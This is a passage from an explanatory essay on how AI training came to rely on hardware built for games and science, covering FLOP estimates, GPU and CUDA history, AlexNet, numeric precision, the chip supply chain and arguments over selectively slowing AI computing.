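# How AI came to depend on hardware built for games, cryptocurrency and science, and whether AI computing can be slowed on its own

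## What training a neural network needs from hardware

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the network on examples. The network processes an example, a second program measures how far the output is from the desired one, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights and are trained this way on trillions of fragments of text.

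The procedure is decades old, but for most of that time computers were too slow for it to work well. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many simple calculations at once, and their makers first sold them to draw game images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the deep learning era, in which networks with many layers came to dominate AI, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training around 2010 to 2012. AI developers did not pay for the invention of the GPU, or for most of the chip factories, programming tools and data centers they later used. Would AI have come later without the customers who did? Could anyone now restrict AI computing without restricting everyone else's? Both answers depend on what training needs from hardware.

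### One layer, one batch

A layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, which can be arranged in a matrix, a grid of three rows and two columns. If four examples go through the layer together, as a batch, their inputs form a 4×3 matrix, and multiplying it by the 3×2 matrix of weights gives all eight outputs. Each output takes three multiplications and three additions (by convention, the count includes adding the first product to zero), so the forward pass takes 48 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total work is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

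Training also has to work backward from the error. The program calculates how the error would change with each weight, so that it can adjust this layer, and how it would change with each input, so that it can pass the correction back to the previous layer. These calculations are also matrix multiplications. The first multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×2 matrix, the second a 4×2 by a 2×3, and each takes another 48 FLOP. With 4 examples and 6 weights, the total is 144 FLOP, or 6 per weight per example.

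The leading 6 does not depend on the sizes chosen. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook that Jacob Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025, derives it for matrices of any shape: two operations per weight and example going forward, four going backward. In a language model the examples are tokens, words or pieces of words, and the rule of thumb becomes

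training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate early on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reached the same figure by counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then tripling the total to include the backward pass. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares each token with others in the text. Attention was usually less than a tenth of the work for GPT-3 and other models of its time, but its share grows with the length of the text. In a model that represents each token with about 8,000 numbers, attention takes more computation than everything else combined once the text passes around 64,000 tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with size, keeps the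 factor of 6 but adds a term for text length.

A second correction applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their weights, so only those weights count. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, describes one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion parameters, but only 55 billion are active for any one token, and Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is an AI accelerator, a data-center chip built mainly to train and run neural networks. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than two centuries to train the model.

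### Why the work suits some machines

Developers shorten the two centuries by splitting the work, which is easy with matrix multiplication. In the small example, none of the eight results depends on another, so eight arithmetic units could compute them at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast units that suit step-by-step work. A GPU has thousands of slower ones, a design that had already proved useful for drawing the pixels of an image.

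Those units sit idle unless numbers reach them in time. Large matrix multiplications are unusually good at keeping them busy, because they do many operations for each number moved. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices takes two billion operations but moves only three million numbers in and out of memory. Doubling the length of each side multiplies the operations by eight but the memory traffic by only four. In *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, Austin and colleagues put the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its main memory, at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The chip can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A layer working in 16-bit numbers therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens to keep the arithmetic units from waiting for memory.

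Nvidia's chips have gained arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024) report in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* that 16-bit matrix arithmetic became 18 times faster between the V100 of 2017 and the B200, while memory bandwidth grew about ninefold. Memory access already slowed training on the V100. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed one layer of BERT, a language model of the period, on V100s. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, because the other steps did little arithmetic and moved a lot of data to and from memory. Programmers have since learned to merge such steps so that intermediate results never leave the chip. In October 2026, Nvidia and academic researchers still described the training of language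 models as dominated by matrix multiplication.

Memory bandwidth matters more for inference, which means running a trained model, than for training. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read the active weights from memory again, though it does little arithmetic with them. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) finds that arithmetic generally limits the matrix work in training, while memory mostly limits text generation. Operators reduce the repeated reading by processing many users' requests in one batch. Even so, a chip that is mediocre for training can be very good for inference.

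Training a large model also requires fast links between chips, without which even thousands of accelerators are a poor substitute for a training cluster. Stored in 16 bits, the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra fill 1.1 trillion bytes, nearly four times the memory of Nvidia's B300, and training must store a good deal besides weights. The model therefore has to be split across many chips, which exchange partial results through an interconnect. Austin and colleagues work through a case in which two of Google's accelerators each do half of a matrix multiplication and then swap their partial sums. With a link of 45 billion bytes per second, the matrices have to be almost 9,000 numbers deep before the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) points out that adding chips makes this harder, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the multiplication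 and smaller pieces involve more traffic per operation.

### Precision, and the case of the weather

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Using fewer bits means less memory, less data to move and smaller circuits. The 64-bit format (FP64, or double precision) keeps about sixteen significant digits, FP32 about seven and FP16 about three. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16, a variant popular in AI, covers the range of FP32 but keeps only two or three digits. A 4-bit format can encode at most sixteen values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 adds a shared scale to each small block of numbers.

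Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic surprisingly well. Training is a long series of small, noisy corrections, and a rounding error in one step mostly adds a little noise that later steps average out. Developers care about the quality of the output, and no single weight has a correct value that rounding could spoil. Training can still fail if the precision is too low in every layer. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 8 billion parameters, trained with every layer in 4 bits, whose training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the layers kept in BF16, a 16-bit format, the model trained on a trillion tokens, and its training error was less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit run. Nvidia also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4 bits, with some layers in higher precision.

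A weather simulation tolerates rounding less well than neural network training does, because its numbers stand for physical quantities and each time step adds a small change to a large value. BF16 numbers near 300 are two apart, so adding half a degree to a temperature of 300 kelvin gives 300 again, however often the program repeats the step. Siegert (2026), in *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, found that rounding real atmospheric data to BF16 typically shifted surface temperatures by 0.57 kelvin. FP16 could not store sea-level pressure at all, because the usual value of around 100,000 pascals is too big for the format.

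Siegert's forecasting programs were themselves neural networks. When temperature, pressure and the rest of the physical state were kept in 32 bits, the networks could run in 16-bit precision (FP16). This made them 1.3 to 3.5 times faster and changed the average forecast error by at most 1.4%.

Science does not always need 64 bits. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues report in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) moved its main physics-based forecasts from 64 to 32 bits in May 2021. According to ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution*, the change freed about 40% of the computing power with negligible effect on the forecasts. A few calculations stayed in 64 bits, including matrix inversion and the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. By 2026 ECMWF's developers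 also had a 32-bit ocean model. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021) found that 32 bits were more than enough and 16 often sufficient, though it tested simplified climate models. Other programs fail at lower precision, but only in specific places. A survey, *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), describes a shallow-water simulation whose solver stalled in 32 bits and mostly recovered once a single running total went back to 64. Science and AI therefore differ in degree, but the gap is large, with science using 32 and 64 bits and AI using 16 down to 4. That gives chip designers a reason to favor one group of customers over the other, and Nvidia's B200 is slower at 64-bit matrix arithmetic than the chip before it.

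Accelerators differ in speed, memory and number formats, so analysts usually total their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's inputs, applies the unit to whole companies in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. In January 2026 Epoch put the world's stock above 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The unit suits training better than inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but high memory bandwidth. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving a chatbot.

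### From lithography to electricity

A training cluster stands at the end of a long chain of suppliers, and nearly every link in it has other customers.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light; only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines for the finest patterns | Makers of phone, PC and memory chips |
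| Leading-edge fabs | Factories running the most advanced process in volume production, the leading-edge node; TSMC of Taiwan dominates | Designers of smartphone, PC and networking chips |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it | A few scientific processors; phones and PCs use ordinary memory from the same companies |
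| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and HBM on one base; TSMC's version is CoWoS | Some scientific and networking chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading US accelerators | Gamers, engineers and scientists buy related GPUs |
| Programming software | Lets programmers use a chip without writing for its circuits; Nvidia's CUDA dates from 2006 | Physicists, medical researchers, banks, cryptocurrency miners |
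| Interconnects | Cables, switches and network chips that carry data between processors | Supercomputing centers and cloud companies |
| Data centers | Buildings with power, cooling and network connections | Web search, video, banking, government |
| Electricity | More than 10 gigawatts for the AI chips in use by January 2026, about twice New York City's consumption | Everyone |

Shortages of packaging and memory have held up the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), CoWoS packaging places the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more and shorter connections than a circuit board. Without those connections, an accelerator could not get near the bandwidth it needs. Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM became the main shortage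 later in 2025. Epoch describes both as products made almost exclusively for AI, whereas the four big US designers used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025.

For decades the upper layers of this chain followed Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law describes an industry's habits and investments, and physics does not guarantee that it will hold. Buyers of PCs and phones paid for much of the progress, and everyone who used chips benefited. But a computer's speed depends on more than transistor density. Dongarra and colleagues compared chip manufacturing with the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers and found that since 2013 the computers had improved far more than transistor density had. Bigger machines and more specialized circuits can account for such a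 gap, and a customer with enough money can order both.

### Shared prerequisites and selective slowing

A shared prerequisite is anything that AI depends on and that other users also need or help to pay for, such as a factory, a machine, a programming language or a trained workforce. The leading-edge fab is a shared prerequisite, but that leaves three questions open: whether AI needed the other markets to get started, whether it still needs them now that AI companies spend enough to pay for factories themselves, and whether someone could slow AI today without affecting the rest of computing. Answering yes to the first doesn't settle the other two. Gamers may have been essential to AI in 2010 but irrelevant by 2026. And even if AI chips and phone chips come out of the same fab, a government might still act at a later stage of the supply chain, where the two are handled separately.

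Selective slowing means restricting the growth of AI computing while leaving other computing largely unaffected. It appeals most clearly to people who think AI is advancing faster than safety research, law or the labor market can follow, and who want more time without disrupting hospitals, weather services and game players. They focus on hardware because it is hard to hide and hard to copy. Sastry and colleagues observe that data, algorithms and trained models spread easily, whereas large AI clusters take thousands of specialized chips, draw a lot of power and depend on very few suppliers. They discuss a dozen ways to use this leverage, including changing the overall pace of AI, but do not agree among themselves on which are desirable. They also propose that controls exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing that is not for AI, which is close to the idea of selective slowing.

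Others oppose any slowing of AI, even if it is well targeted. They expect AI to speed up medicine and science, so they think delay would also harm people, and they doubt that rival countries would hold back. Some fear the controls more than the technology. Sastry and colleagues, who favor some governance of computing power, concede that such governance can threaten privacy and concentrate power, that better algorithms can make up for missing chips, and that restrictions invite smuggling. Another worry is a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a restriction and permits a sudden jump when the restriction ends. How serious this is depends on the restriction, because chips can accumulate under a cap on training runs but not under a cap on chip production.

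## From game graphics to AlexNet, 1995 to 2013

In the mid-1990s a few companies began selling cards for home PCs that drew the graphics in three-dimensional games. Nvidia, then two years old, released its first chip in 1995. These companies were not planning for neural networks. Their chips later became useful for AI because drawing a scene and running a network involve much the same arithmetic, and games had by then made that arithmetic very cheap.

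### Triangles, pixels and identical circuits

A game stores its world as a mesh of triangles. To draw one frame, the hardware multiplies the coordinates of every corner, or vertex, by a 4×4 matrix to get its position on the screen. It then finds the pixels that each triangle covers and computes each pixel's color from the lighting and a texture, which is a stored image of the surface. It uses the same formula for every pixel, and no pixel's color depends on its neighbor's.

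The difficulty is the number of pixels. The industry analyst Jon Peddie points out in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?* (2017) that an HD screen has more than two million, and that a game has to redraw most of them at least 30 times a second. That means computing about 60 million pixel colors a second. A single processor core running at 3 GHz would have only about 50 clock cycles for each, and many games color the same pixel several times per frame. Chip designers met the demand by putting many copies of the same circuit side by side. Twice as many copies could color roughly twice as many pixels, so designers had an obvious use for the extra transistors that each new generation of chip factories made possible.

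Engineers wired each processing stage of early graphics chips into the silicon, so a game could adjust the settings but not the steps (Peddie, 2025, *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*). Game makers wanted water, skin and metal to look different, which no fixed set of formulas could provide. From about 2001 the chips therefore accepted shaders, short programs that a game loads onto the card. A vertex shader runs once for every corner of a triangle, and a pixel shader once for every pixel. Texas Instruments had introduced a programmable graphics chip in 1986, but the new chips also had many parallel units and a price that a teenager might afford.

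A pixel shader could read from textures, but it could only set the four numbers that describe its own pixel, and it could not pass a result to a neighboring pixel. This restriction, which mattered a great deal later, let the chip process pixels in any order and as many at a time as it had circuits for. Programmers writing shaders were therefore writing parallel code without having to think about it.

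At first, vertex shaders and pixel shaders ran on separate circuits, and one set was often idle while the other was busy. In 2006 Nvidia replaced both with a single pool of identical cores that could do either job (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 of these cores. Nvidia had made the change for games, but the result closely resembled a general-purpose parallel computer.

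### Who paid for the design

A chip costs far more to design than to copy. Suppose a new graphics chip costs $300 million to design. If 30 million people buy one, each pays $10 toward the design. If the only customers are 3,000 laboratories, each must pay $100,000. Few laboratories in the 2000s would have paid that for a neural-network chip of uncertain value. Game players paid their share without noticing when they bought new graphics cards, which they did every few years because new games ran badly on old ones.

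Sales volumes are hard to establish. Peddie estimates that Nvidia and AMD, which had bought Nvidia's Canadian rival ATI, together sold tens of millions of graphics processors a month around 2006. This rough figure probably includes the basic graphics chips in office PCs, but even a tenth of it would be far more than researchers could have bought.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* that special hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster". They described it as expensive, unreliable and poorly documented, with no software libraries, and obsolete within a few years. Researchers could not share their results with colleagues who lacked the same machine. One of the three had been through several such failures, with analog chips, reconfigurable chips and parallel computers. A high-end graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to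 $500. The next generation of cards would run the same code faster, and the latest upgrade had doubled the speed of their program.

They expected GPUs' advantage over ordinary processors to grow, and it did. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 32-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled about every 1.7 years from the mid-2000s to 2025. But the top GPUs did not stay cheap. Nvidia's best data-center GPU of 2025 cost almost five times as much as the leading server and workstation processors from Intel and AMD.

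### Calculations disguised as pictures

Before 2007, scientists had to describe a calculation as a drawing to run it on a graphics card. Laboratories began doing this in earnest around 2004, with problems from physics, geometry and image processing.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a network that found text in images and video. The network classified each window of 11×11 pixels as text or not. The researchers batched many windows so that one matrix multiplication handled them all. Their program stored the weights as one texture and the input windows as another, then had the card draw a single rectangle covering the whole screen. When a card stretches a brick pattern across a wall, it calculates which point of the texture belongs to each pixel. Oh and Jung set the rectangle's corners so that this calculation matched each pixel with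 one row of the weights and one column of the inputs. The pixel shader multiplied the row by the column, added up the products and wrote the sum as the pixel's color, so the finished picture was the product of the two matrices. After another pass applied the network's threshold function, the picture could serve as the input texture for the next layer.

On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, this ran about 20 times as fast as on the PC's processor. Creating the textures took almost nine-tenths of the card's time, and the arithmetic took very little. The researchers had already trained the network, so the experiment did not test the card on training, which AI also needs.

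Steinkraus and colleagues moved the training onto the card as well. Their two-layer network learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 small training images. Each training step used about twenty different shaders. Pixels could not pass results to one another, so to add up a row of products, the program had to store partial products as an image and then shrink that image over several passes. Data moved slowly between the card and the processor, especially toward the processor, so the weights stayed on the card throughout.

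The gain was modest. With 1,000 units in its hidden layer, the network trained 3.3 times as fast on an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra as it did with the team's ordinary code on a Pentium 4. Intel sold a library of tuned mathematical routines that more than doubled the Pentium's speed, leaving the card only 1.5 times as fast. On a network with 200 hidden units, the Pentium was faster.

An ATI card in the same experiment was faster still, but the network it trained had about twice the error rate. The card calculated in 24 bits, which is enough for colors, but rounding erased training corrections smaller than roughly a hundred-thousandth of a weight. Nvidia now trains large models mostly in 4 bits, which works because modern programs keep a second copy of the weights in higher precision and add the corrections there. The ATI card had nowhere to keep such a copy. Nvidia's card worked in 32 bits, so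 it was as accurate as the Pentium.

A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. Doing this directly takes many small calculations, so they copied each patch of the image into its own row of a large matrix and covered all the positions with one matrix multiplication. The copying used extra memory, but it let them use existing matrix routines tuned for ordinary processors. The networks ran three to four times as fast on a graphics card as with simple processor code, and the tuned processor routines were not much slower than the graphics card.

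These results did not lead many researchers to switch to graphics cards, because the speed-ups were small and programmers had to master shading languages that assumed a knowledge of computer graphics. Jang, Park and Jung (2008) complain about these languages in *Neural network implementation using cuda and openmp*. Jung, who had also worked on the 2004 text detector, had switched to a new tool by 2008.

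### CUDA

Nvidia announced the new tool, a programming system called CUDA, in 2006 and released it in 2007. Ian Buck, one of the three researchers behind the 2005 handwriting experiment, had moved from Stanford to Nvidia by the time the results came out, and he later led CUDA's development. Other Stanford researchers who had worked on AMD's chips founded a company, PeakStream, to sell software for computing on GPUs. Google bought PeakStream in 2007, and according to Peddie it disappeared into the company.

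With CUDA, a programmer writes a function in a language close to C, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it, called threads. Each thread has a number, which the function uses to choose its piece of the data. The programmer doesn't have to deal with triangles, textures or screens, and threads can read and write any part of the card's memory. Threads in the same group can also wait for one another and share a small, very fast memory, which was 16 kilobytes on the cards of 2008. This removed the most troublesome rule of the pixel shader. Threads that have each multiplied a few numbers can add up their results in the shared memory, without drawing and shrinking a series of images. Nvidia also supplied routines for common operations such as matrix multiplication, so many users didn't have to write their own.

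Getting good performance from a graphics card still took skill. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed the multiplication of two 1,000×1,000 matrices on a GTX 280. It took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was calculation and the rest was copying numbers between the PC's memory and the card's. A program that sent every multiplication to the card separately would have wasted almost all of the card's computing power.

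Nvidia's accounts did not show what CUDA cost. Peddie calls it a "big bet" that the company made in 2005, when nearly all buyers of its chips wanted to play games or design products. Nvidia paid for the language and the libraries, and it helped hundreds of universities offer courses. It also gave up space on its chips. The GTX 280's processor was Nvidia's first with circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which engineers and physicists wanted but games did not use. People who bought the card for games therefore paid for some hardware meant for scientific work. This suited Nvidia because one design could serve both markets.

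Nvidia put CUDA on its gaming cards as well as its expensive professional ones, and still does, although limiting it to the professional cards would have been cheaper. A student who owned a suitable gaming PC therefore already had a parallel computer and could download the software for free. Nobody had to apply for a grant or for time on a shared machine, and a program that worked in one laboratory would run in any other with a similar card. The large number of potential users also made it worthwhile to write libraries. Apple developed an alternative, OpenCL, which runs on chips from several manufacturers, but neural-network researchers mostly chose CUDA, which tied their programs to Nvidia's hardware.

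### Weeks become days

Raina and colleagues at Stanford wanted to train deep belief networks, a type of network that learns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. Recent networks of this type had fewer than 4 million weights, because larger ones took weeks to train. The team kept all the weights in the graphics card's memory and sent the training examples over in large blocks. For a layer with 45 million weights, the GTX 280 processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor needed almost 35 hours. This speed-up of 72.6 times is hard to dismiss, because the processor was running one of the best-tuned matrix libraries available. The team estimated that training a network with 100 million weights would take about a day instead of several weeks.

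The gain depended heavily on the size of the matrices. It was 12.9-fold for a layer with about 600,000 weights. It was about 10-fold for networks in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, because the card had to do many small multiplications instead of a few large ones.

Researchers in Lugano, Switzerland, used the same model of card to test whether networks with many layers simply needed more training. Many specialists believed that ordinary backpropagation, the decades-old procedure of working backward from the error, failed in such networks, and they had devised elaborate ways around the problem. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain backpropagation on networks with up to nine hidden layers, and distorted the MNIST digits slightly in every round so that the networks rarely trained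 on the same image twice. The best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

Training this network took 114.5 hours on a desktop PC with one GTX 280. The card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the PC's processor, which would have needed about half a year. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". One test on small images of digits is too little evidence for such a broad claim, but it did show that at least one supposed limit of the algorithm had been a limit of the computers. Other evidence is needed to judge whether faster hardware could have arrived without gamers, and so whether AI's timing depended on them.

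| Experiment | Card | Task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | ATI Radeon 9700 Pro | Finding text in images (running only) | About 20 times a PC processor |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | Training on handwritten digits | 3.3 times ordinary code, 1.5 times tuned code |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | A card from before CUDA | Convolutional networks for reading characters | 3 to 4 times ordinary code |
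| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Nvidia GTX 280 | Training deep belief networks on photographs | 10 to 73 times tuned code on two cores |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Nvidia GTX 280 | Training on handwritten digits | 40 times a PC processor |

The figures are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own task and its own processor code to compare against. A graphics card looks much better against a processor running simple code than against one running Intel's library. The 2005 and 2009 experiments, however, both compared training on a card with carefully tuned processor code. The card's advantage grew from 1.5 times in the first to at least 9 times in the second, and faster chips, CUDA and larger matrices all contributed.

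### AlexNet

MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and each show one of ten digits. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that paid workers had sorted into categories, was a far harder test. Its annual competition used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses for each test image. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the competition with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's five guesses for 15.3% of the images. The runner-up, which relied on image features designed by hand, failed on 26.2%.

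AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that Nvidia had launched in 2010 at about $500 for the standard version. Krizhevsky used a version with 3 gigabytes of memory, which was still too little for the network the team wanted, so they put half of each layer's units on each card. The cards could read each other's memory directly, without going through the PC's. To keep them from spending much of their time exchanging data, the team allowed the exchange only at certain layers. Units in the third of the five convolutional layers and in the three final layers received data from both cards, while units in the second, fourth and fifth layers received data only from their own card. The split network's error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters, and it took slightly less time to train.

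The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still far ahead of the runner-up, which had also combined several programs. Besides graphics cards, the new ImageNet dataset and two techniques contributed to the result. The team used a simpler threshold function that made training several times faster, and they randomly switched off units to keep the network from merely memorizing its examples. Cireşan's group had already won several smaller contests with convolutional networks on GPUs, but ImageNet was the test that computer-vision researchers cared about. Within a few years most of them had switched to neural networks and bought graphics cards.

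Training AlexNet took very little computation by today's standards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) measured about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580. At that rate, two cards running for five and a half days would do about 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in around 20 minutes at its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the improvement comes from tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication that Nvidia began adding to its GPUs in 2017.

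### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve gaming cards

Google had meanwhile trained a much larger network without any graphics cards. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, of the kind Google had in abundance for its web services. The network had a billion weights and trained for three days on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Although the frames were unlabeled, one of its units came to respond mainly to human faces and another to cat faces. After further training with labels, the network put 15.8% of ImageNet pictures in the correct one of 22,000 categories, compared with a previous best of 9.3%.

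Few universities could have attempted this. Coates and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia set out to do the same with parts anyone could buy. The group included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the Google network. Each server held four GTX 680s, the gaming card that followed the GTX 580 series. Three servers were enough to repeat the experiment with faces and cats, and sixteen could train a network with more than 11 billion weights.

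| | Google | Three GPU servers | Sixteen GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors that did the main work | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | About 2 days | About 3 days |
| Best unit's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 64.8% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Google used 333 times as many machines as the smaller Stanford system, and 1,333 processor cores for each of that system's GPUs. Neither team published a price. The Register (2013), citing Wired, gave about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's, a ratio of 50 to 1. The article applied the $20,000 figure to the sixteen-server system, but that system's 64 GTX 680s alone would have cost almost $32,000 at their launch price of $499 each. The figure makes more sense for the three-server system. The $1 million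 figure also looks doubtful, since it allows only $1,000 for each 16-core machine. If Google's machines cost more than that, the true ratio was above 50 to 1.

Google's 16,000 cores were, on paper, over ten times as powerful as the twelve GPUs that matched them, so the result doesn't mean that one GPU was as fast as 1,333 cores. A GTX 680 managed about 10¹² FLOP/s with well-written code, so twelve managed about 12 × 10¹². A server core of the time could reach at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which gave the cluster a combined peak of at least 160 × 10¹². Most of that power must have gone unused. Le and colleagues explain that they assigned some cores to reading data and others to sending it, which left only part of the 16,000 for arithmetic. Each of the neural network's five copies was also spread across 169 machines, which all had to exchange results over an ordinary computer network. Twelve GPUs in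 three machines had much less data to send. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of concentrating arithmetic in a few machines as much as the speed of graphics chips.

Google also trained all the layers together, while the Stanford group trained them one at a time, which is easier. Coates and colleagues changed the network to suit the hardware, too. Their first GPU program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s, less than a third of what the cards could do, because each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, which made the matrix multiplications too small. They regrouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, and the larger multiplications ran at nearly full speed. This took experts a lot of time, which the $20,000 does not include. Google's software, DistBelief, handled the exchange of data automatically and could keep running when machines were slow or failed. The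 Stanford system matched Google's at recognizing faces and cats, but the group did not repeat the ImageNet test with 22,000 categories, which was the result that mattered most to computer vision.

Enough ordinary processors could still outperform a GPU. Google's engineers reported that their cluster trained a modestly sized speech-recognition network in less than a tenth of the time one GPU needed. But gaming cards let more researchers take part. Coates and colleagues stressed that others could easily assemble a system like theirs, whereas most could not afford one like Google's.

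The network with 11 billion weights was slightly worse than the smaller one at recognizing faces, and clearly worse at recognizing cats and human bodies. The group had more computing power than its learning method could use. Networks that learned from labeled pictures, as AlexNet did, soon made better use of that much computing power, and language models later used far more. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has about 50 times as many weights as the largest Stanford network.

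The sixteen servers needed fast connections as well as gaming cards. An ordinary office network took at least 8 seconds to copy the weights that fit on a single card, about a gigabyte, while the card needed only milliseconds to calculate a correction from one image. The group solved this with InfiniBand, a much faster type of connection, and with software for passing messages between machines. Both were already standard in supercomputers.

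## What deep learning took from supercomputing

A supercomputer is a large set of processors, joined by a fast network, that can work together on one calculation. Governments have paid for most of them, to forecast weather, design nuclear weapons and study physics. Long before deep learning, the people who programmed these machines had to multiply large matrices quickly and keep thousands of processors busy on one problem. They published most of their solutions, which AI researchers could use for free.

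### A standard matrix multiplication

A few lines of code can multiply two matrices, but they will run slowly. For two 1,000×1,000 matrices, the obvious program does a billion multiplications and may fetch two billion numbers from memory, two for each multiplication. A tuned program cuts the matrices into tiles, say 100×100, that fit in the small, fast memory on the processor. It loads two tiles (20,000 numbers), does the million multiplications that pair their numbers, and moves on to the next two. There are 1,000 pairs of tiles, so it fetches 20 million numbers in all, a hundredth as many. The best tile size depends on the processor, so someone has to redo the tuning for each new design.

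In 1979 Charles Lawson and three colleagues published the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS), a list of common operations with fixed names and inputs. Specialists could write a fast version for each computer, and any program that used the BLAS would run on that computer unchanged. The first list covered operations on single rows or columns of numbers. An extension published in 1990 added matrix multiplication, under the name GEMM.

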